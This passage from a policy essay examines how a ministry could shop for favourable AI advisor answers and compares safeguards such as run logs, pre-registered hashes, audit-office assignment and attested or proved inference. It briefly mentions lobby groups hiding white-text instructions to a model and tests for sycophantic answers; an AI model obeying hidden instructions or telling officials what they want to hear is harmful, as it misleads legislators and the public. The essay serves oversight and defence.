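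For the clinics, the list might contain three models, four wordings of the question, two system prompts and three sets of documents, which makes 72 configurations. Running each one five times takes 360 runs, or $36 at ten cents a run. Suppose 18 of the 72 configurations endorse the closures in most of their runs. The overall share is 25%, and a breakdown by documents might explain it:

| Documents supplied | Configurations | Endorsed the closures |
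|---|---|---|
| The ministry's file | 24 | 16 |
| The ministry's file plus the ambulance study | 24 | 1 |
| A file that Parliament's researchers put together | 24 | 1 |

In this invented example, the advisor's answer is mostly yes only when nobody gives it the ambulance study. A reader can then ask why the ministry left the study out.

The 25% is not the probability that the closures are right, because the configurations share many mistakes. The ministry could also inflate the share by adding near-copies of a favourable prompt to the list. Baumann and colleagues exclude only clearly unreasonable configurations, such as those with badly specified prompts, and accept that what counts as reasonable depends on context. Somebody other than the ministry should therefore draw up the list, perhaps letting the ministry and its critics add two wordings each.

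A list like that makes rehearsal much less useful. The share doesn't depend on how many prompts the official tried at home, and the best one counts as only one wording among several. A slanted question also counts only once. Selective documents are harder to deal with, because the list will include the ambulance study only if somebody outside the ministry knows it exists.

### Reporting a change of configuration

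A change report for AI needs a definition of "change" that officials can't easily get around. If it covered only changes of model, the ministry could keep rewriting the system prompt without reporting it. A better definition would cover any difference between the configuration that gave the cited answer and the one that first answered a question on the subject. It should include updates by the developer, since a company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

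The report would give the date, who asked for the change and why, and how the advisor answered the same question under the old and new configurations in, say, 20 runs each. For example, the ministry might report that it rewrote the system prompt on March 12 because the old one gave too little weight to the deficit, and that endorsements rose from 2 in 20 to 15 in 20. Even if the reason was good, Parliament would know that the endorsement depended on a particular view of the deficit, and could debate that view.

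This safeguard is best suited to claimed repairs. A single report can't show whether the ministry would have made the same repair after a welcome answer, but a series of reports might. If a ministry repaired faults regardless of the answers, some repairs would move the answers towards its policies and others would move them away. If both directions were equally likely, ten repairs in a row would all favour the ministry about once in a thousand times. They may not be equally likely, since a model could start with a real bias against closures. A lopsided record is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove shopping.

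In auditing, the main check on a change report is the former auditor's letter. A discarded configuration can't provide one, because it has no memory of the episode and the ministry may have deleted it. The log has to take the letter's place, so somebody other than the ministry must hold a copy. Each entry could go to the national audit office as the tool creates it. For grant-giving agencies, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) recommends a log that only allows additions and makes later edits or deletions detectable.

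Rerunning a discarded configuration has one advantage over a letter from a former auditor, who may keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. The audit office can repeat the test as often as it likes, but only while the old model is available, and developers retire old versions. If the model is open, the office can keep its own copy.

### Rotating models, or asking several at once

Rotation is meant to weaken the tie between a client and an advisor who wants to keep the client's fees. A model earns no fees and doesn't become attached to a ministry over time, but officials learn which prompts work and adjust the system prompt over months. Switching to a new model would make some of that knowledge useless, though it would also give officials an acceptable reason to start adjusting the system prompt again.

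Rotating AI advisors slows a ministry's search for a model that endorses its policy if someone else picks each model. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of endorsing a bad policy, independently of the others. A ministry that can use any of them today has a 67% chance of getting at least one endorsement. If someone else picks one model a year, the chance is 20% in the first year and reaches 67% only if the ministry asks again each year for five years. If the ministry picks each successor itself, it can test all the candidates first, and rotation only gives it more attempts.

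A department could test whether rotation works by asking its tool the same fifty policy questions every month. If endorsements fell after each scheduled change of model and then gradually rose again as officials adjusted the prompt, rotation would be helping somewhat. If endorsements jumped at each change, the department would probably be choosing models based on their answers.

A fixed panel seems more promising. The ministry would put the question to the same five models every time and publish all five answers. Suppose, as before, that each model endorses 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones, and that Parliament starts out undecided. If the models' answers are independent, a majority of the panel endorses 94% of good policies and 6% of bad ones, so a majority endorsement should raise Parliament's belief from 0.50 to 0.94. If the models all agree on half of all questions and answer independently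 on the rest, a majority endorsement should raise Parliament's belief to 0.87, which is still better than the 0.80 from asking one model honestly.

In practice the gain may be smaller, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text. AlgorithmWatch tells officials to treat similar chatbot answers as "shared influence", not as agreement between independent advisors. A ministry that chose its own panel could also fill it with sympathetic models, because developers, according to Frazier and Reddie, shape their models' character in different ways and have no legal duty to disclose how.

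A panel also doesn't stop a deployer from changing the question or the documents. If a ministry rewrote its question ten times and all the answers were independent, it would have a 45% chance of getting at least one panel majority for a bad policy. So the question has to stay fixed as well as the panel.

### Having somebody else ask the question

Under assignment, the ministry would no longer operate the advisor. An audit office or the legislature's research service would do it, in roughly these steps:

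1. The ministry announces its proposal and sends the research service its evidence.
2. The service publishes a list of the documents and gives everybody else two weeks to add to it.
3. It writes the question and the system prompt, and checks whether the answer changes when the prompt states a different concern or audience.
4. It draws a model by lot from an approved list and runs the question a fixed number of times.
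5. It sends every answer to the ministry, the opposition and the public at the same moment.

AlgorithmWatch calls the check in step 3 a swap test and recommends it for detecting sycophancy. If the AI advisor's recommendation changes materially when only the stated audience changes, the service should report this, and Parliament should give the answer little weight.

Under assignment, the official no longer controls the wording, so rehearsing beforehand would show only roughly what the research service will find. Slanting the question or making a false repair would require the service's help. The ministry could still withhold documents, because it holds most of the data on its own clinics. Step 2 helps with studies that exist elsewhere. For example, the ambulance service could send its travel times directly to the research service, so the ministry couldn't withhold them. An internal memo that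 nobody outside the ministry has seen would stay hidden.

The ministry could also choose not to consult the AI advisor. If rehearsal suggested that the AI would advise against the closures, the minister could defend them without mentioning AI. Parliament would not hear a misleading endorsement, but over the years the public would hear mostly about the cases in which the AI had supported the ministry. To prevent this, the law could require an AI analysis for every decision of a certain kind, or make each request public when the ministry files it.

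Frazier and Reddie propose an American institution close to this, a Commission on Public AI Use that would test models before the government relied on them. Expert committees would write sealed cases, and a representative panel of citizens drawn by lot would decide each one and give its reasons. The commission would then compare the models' verdicts and reasoning with the panel's. Developers could not train their models for the test because they would not see the cases beforehand.

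The commission would help choose models but wouldn't put individual policy questions to them, so a ministry could still try different prompts on an approved model until it endorsed the ministry's policy. Frazier and Reddie also acknowledge a weakness in the commission's measure, which rewards models for reasoning as the public does, even where the public is mistaken. A model that did well could be too quick to endorse a popular bad policy. But sealed cases would suit an assigned advisor, since officials can't prepare for a question they haven't seen.

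### Registering the question before the first run

A ministry that wants to keep control of its advisor could instead commit to its setup in advance. It would create one file containing the question, documents, system prompt, model version, settings, number of runs and a rule for what counts as an endorsement. It would then lodge the file's cryptographic hash with the audit office before running anything.

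A hash is a short string that a public formula calculates from a file. The widely used formula SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to the file. The ministry should add a long random number to the file. Without it, an outsider could guess a short question, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match.

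The ministry can therefore keep the file secret until the minister's announcement, then publish it. Anybody can then compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the audit office received and dated. A match proves that this exact file existed on that date. Any later change to the file would need a second registration, which would make the change visible.

The match doesn't prove that the file is fair or complete, that nobody ran the question earlier, or that the answer came from the registered model. Because hashes are easy to make, the ministry could also register fifty, run all fifty files and publish the one that gave the answer it wanted. The registry should therefore number every entry, state in plain words which decision it concerns, and require the ministry to disclose the files behind all its entries on a decision once the minister cites one of them.

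The registry's main weakness is that an official can try prompts privately and register one that produces the desired answer. To reduce this advantage, the audit office could introduce something the official can't predict after it receives the hash. It could randomly select one of twenty paraphrases of the question, or choose the random number that controls how the model picks its words. This would often eliminate a yes that depended on a lucky phrase or a lucky draw, but not one that came from a thoroughly slanted system prompt.

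### Proving which model gave the answer

Registration would mean little if the ministry could register one model and quote another. Trusted hardware and mathematical proofs are two ways to link the answer to the registered file.

Some modern processors can run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The chip computes a hash of whatever it loads there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. Bicakci applies the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency publishes signed hashes of the model, scoring rules and prompt template it has approved. The sealed area then produces a signed and dated bundle for each application, containing the hashes of

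- the original application and the cleaned-up text that the model read;
- the model, rules and prompt; and
- the model's answer.

An auditor can check the bundle without seeing the model or the scoring rules. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar chain of signatures that covers the system prompt and each party's documents. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the same kind of hardware runs safety tests on a model, and users can later check that they are using the model that passed. Parliament could use this to confirm that the advice a minister quoted came from a configuration the audit office had already examined.

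Recording two hashes per document would help against selective files by showing whether the model read what somebody submitted. The cleaning step in Bicakci's system would also help if the ministry feeds in responses to a public consultation. A lobby group could hide instructions to the model in white text, and the system would remove that text and report what it had removed. Neither measure would help if the ministry never put a study into the system.

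Attestation adds little overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an Nvidia H100 chip in which trusted hardware reduced output by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once, and by 15.4% with only one. Ownership of the machine is a bigger problem, because somebody with physical access may be able to extract its secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers showed this in 2025 by fitting a device between a computer's memory and its socket. This attack is harder in a guarded data centre, but if the ministry runs the data centre, the guards work for the party that Parliament wants to check. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 verification researchers, adds that in May such hardware was generally unsuitable for the largest models.

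A mathematical proof of inference avoids trusting the chip. The party that runs the model first publishes a commitment to its parameters, a kind of hash. It then attaches a proof to each answer, which anyone can check without repeating the computation. Until recently this looked hopeless. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

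*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) can now prove an exchange of 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. The old estimate was higher partly because it assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas Sable checks a finished exchange in one pass. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than the system behind that estimate, but a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. Published proving times for other systems range from about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026), so proving 1,000 tokens could take from 20 seconds to 15 minutes.

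Three features of Sable suit the clinic case. The person checking the proof must have the whole text the model received, including the system prompt, so a proof made with hidden instructions will fail. Sable also proves that the answer ended where the model ended it, so the ministry couldn't cut off "provided that ambulance cover improves" and still show a valid proof. Finally, Sable calculates the random draw partly from a number the client supplies. If the audit office supplied that number, the ministry couldn't pick a draw that suited it. Solberg warns that a server could still refuse to answer until it received a number that gave the desired draw, and suggests counting refusals.

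Sable suits only open models, because each proof reveals a little about the model's parameters and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. Its proofs also cover only the output of a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the simplified version's most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time, although two other simplified models scored within two percentage points of their originals on standard tests. A ministry would have to use the simplified version from the start, because Sable couldn't prove where an existing ChatGPT answer came from.

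Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, does this while keeping the model's parameters secret. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this costs 70 to 95 times as much as ordinary use. According to Solberg, who built the rival system, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default and doesn't check the random draw, and a shortened reply passes as a complete one.

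Faster methods check only samples of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a record of the computation took 5.8 milliseconds on a model for which a full proof took 388 seconds. Sampling works well against a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, because that changes most of the computation, but it works badly against a ministry that wants to change one word of a policy verdict, such as "unjustified" to "justified". Under the default settings in Song's system, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in an answer and still pass. Song says the system isn't designed to catch small edits to the output.

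If the ministry uses an open model, the audit office may not need any of this, because it can load the same model, repeat the registered question and compare the answers. Song says rerunning works when the checker has the parameters, the full prompt and the random number. An audit office could have all three, which customers of a closed service never do. Even without tampering, tiny rounding differences can make the answers diverge, and methods such as DiFR aim to tell the two causes apart.

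Even a perfect proof that an AI advisor endorsed a policy doesn't show whether the ministry received five refusals first. To expose this kind of shopping for approval, the sealed environment or the audit office must also record every run before releasing its answer, including runs the ministry doesn't want to cite.

### An advisor that objects

Developers could train models to make it harder for deployers to shop for an endorsement. When asked to endorse the closures, a model might answer that its instructions put unusual weight on the deficit, or that the file has no information about how far patients would have to travel.

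Models don't seem to do much of this yet. For its April 2026 note, Forethought compared its ideal advice in several high-stakes scenarios with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one scenario, an AI company's chief executive asked whether to pause development after worrying test results. The models mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the executive was making the decision or mentioned likely biases. This was exploratory work done in a couple of days, so it is weak evidence about how models behave in general.

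Forethought's proposed wording would have models question the process more when stakes are high, but not reframe a question if they expect this to frustrate the user. Objections usually frustrate an official who wants an endorsement, so this exception could apply just where an objection is most useful. For advice to governments, a developer might do better to require the model to include one plain sentence about any instruction that favours a conclusion, whether or not the user would welcome it.

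The developer controls this behaviour at first, but the deployer can get around it. A ministry can tell the model in the system prompt not to discuss its instructions, choose a model that discloses less, or retrain an open one. It can also leave the objection out when it quotes the answer. A developer could refuse to let deployers switch the disclosure off, but it would be policing a customer whose contract it wants to keep, as auditors do. Unless the model can see earlier conversations, it also can't detect that this is the official's sixth attempt.

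Objections would be more useful alongside a log. If the audit office received the AI advisor's full answer, it could check whether the minister had left out a warning about the missing travel times.

### The safeguards against the four evasions

| Safeguard | Rehearsal on a private account | Slanted question | Selected documents | Claimed technical repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published configuration and run log | Misses it | Shows the wording | Shows what went in, not what is missing | Shows the answers before and after |
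| Share across many configurations | Removes most of the benefit | Exposes it, if others write alternatives | Exposes it, if others add documents | Counts both versions |
| Change report | Misses it | Catches it only if the wording changed | Catches it only if the file changed | Strongest here: requires a reason and a comparison |
| Rotation | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Supplies an excuse for more repairs |
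| Fixed panel of models | Reduces luck with one model | No effect | No effect | Little effect unless the question is fixed too |
| Assignment | Removes most of the benefit, but the ministry may decide not to ask | Prevents it, if the office is independent | Helps with documents that outsiders have | Takes the decision away from the ministry |
| Registration in advance | Misses it, unless the registry adds a random element | Records it | Records what went in | Requires a new registration |
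| Attested or proved computation | Misses it | Shows the exact prompt, if the checker may see it | Shows which files the model read | Shows which version ran |
| Advisor that objects | Misses it | May reveal it | May notice an obvious gap | Little effect |

No safeguard in the table reliably uncovers a document that only the ministry has. Finding one requires a whistleblower, a court order or an auditor with the right to search the ministry's files.

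### Cost, secrecy and room to improve

Computing would cost very little. In the earlier example, the 72 configurations cost $36 to run, and proofs for all 360 runs would add about $23 at Sable's price. Labor would cost far more, because somebody has to write fair wordings, collect documents from critics and read hundreds of answers. This is another reason to limit the duty to answers that ministers cite, and perhaps to reserve the full procedure for large decisions. Bicakci similarly suggests lighter checks for small grants than for large ones.

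The need for secrecy is a more serious objection, because officials may stop asking awkward questions if the records could be published. The citation trigger helps, but an official can't know in advance which subjects a minister will later mention. One compromise would be to publish the number of runs and the share that endorsed the policy, and let a parliamentary committee read the text in private. For a military question, the ministry could show the file only to members with security clearance and publish its hash, which would reveal any later change to the file without disclosing its contents.

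The rules should also allow honest improvements. A ministry that had to defend every correction might keep a bad system prompt to avoid the paperwork. Instead, the rules could let it change the prompt as often as it liked while developing the tool on old questions, such as clinic closures from ten years ago whose effects are now known. Before asking about the current closures, the ministry would freeze and register the configuration. If it then found a real fault, like clinic data from the wrong region, it could fix the fault and publish both answers. Officials could still try several phrasings, as AlgorithmWatch advises, as long as they reported all the results.

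### Who could make a government comply

The SEC can punish a company that files a false change report, and an English judge can refuse to admit a second expert's evidence. No regulator has similar power over a national government, so the ministry would apply most of these safeguards to itself, under rules that its own party may have the votes to change.

Custody of the records is the easiest part to move elsewhere. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if an agency keeps the list of approved configurations that auditors use to check its work, and would prefer that a regulator or another independent body hold it. An audit office that reports to the legislature could hold that list, the run logs, and the registered hashes. It could then report a gap in the ministry's log without the ministry's permission.

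The audit office needs protection too. Frazier and Reddie would have their commission copy the rules of the US Sentencing Commission, under which no party can hold more than a bare majority of seats, members serve staggered six-year terms, and nobody can remove them without cause. The office's budget also needs protection, because a government that can't dismiss an auditor may still be able to cut the funding for staff.

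If somebody sues, a judge reviewing the closures could disregard an AI analysis that came without a complete log. This would work like the English rule on changing experts, but it would not help with decisions that nobody can challenge in court.

In Parliament, the equivalent would be a standing rule that a minister who cites an AI answer must give members the log the same day. A government with a secure majority could vote to waive the rule, but only openly. Opposition parties and journalists could also treat any AI endorsement without a log as worthless, which requires no law. But the students in Farina and colleagues' experiment gave selected evidence too much credit, so some voters would probably still believe the minister.

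Private accounts would remain the hardest to police. A department can forbid staff to use them for official work, but it has no record of what an official types at home. The company that runs the chatbot will normally release its records only under a legal order, and an investigator will rarely have grounds to ask for one unless a colleague reports the official.
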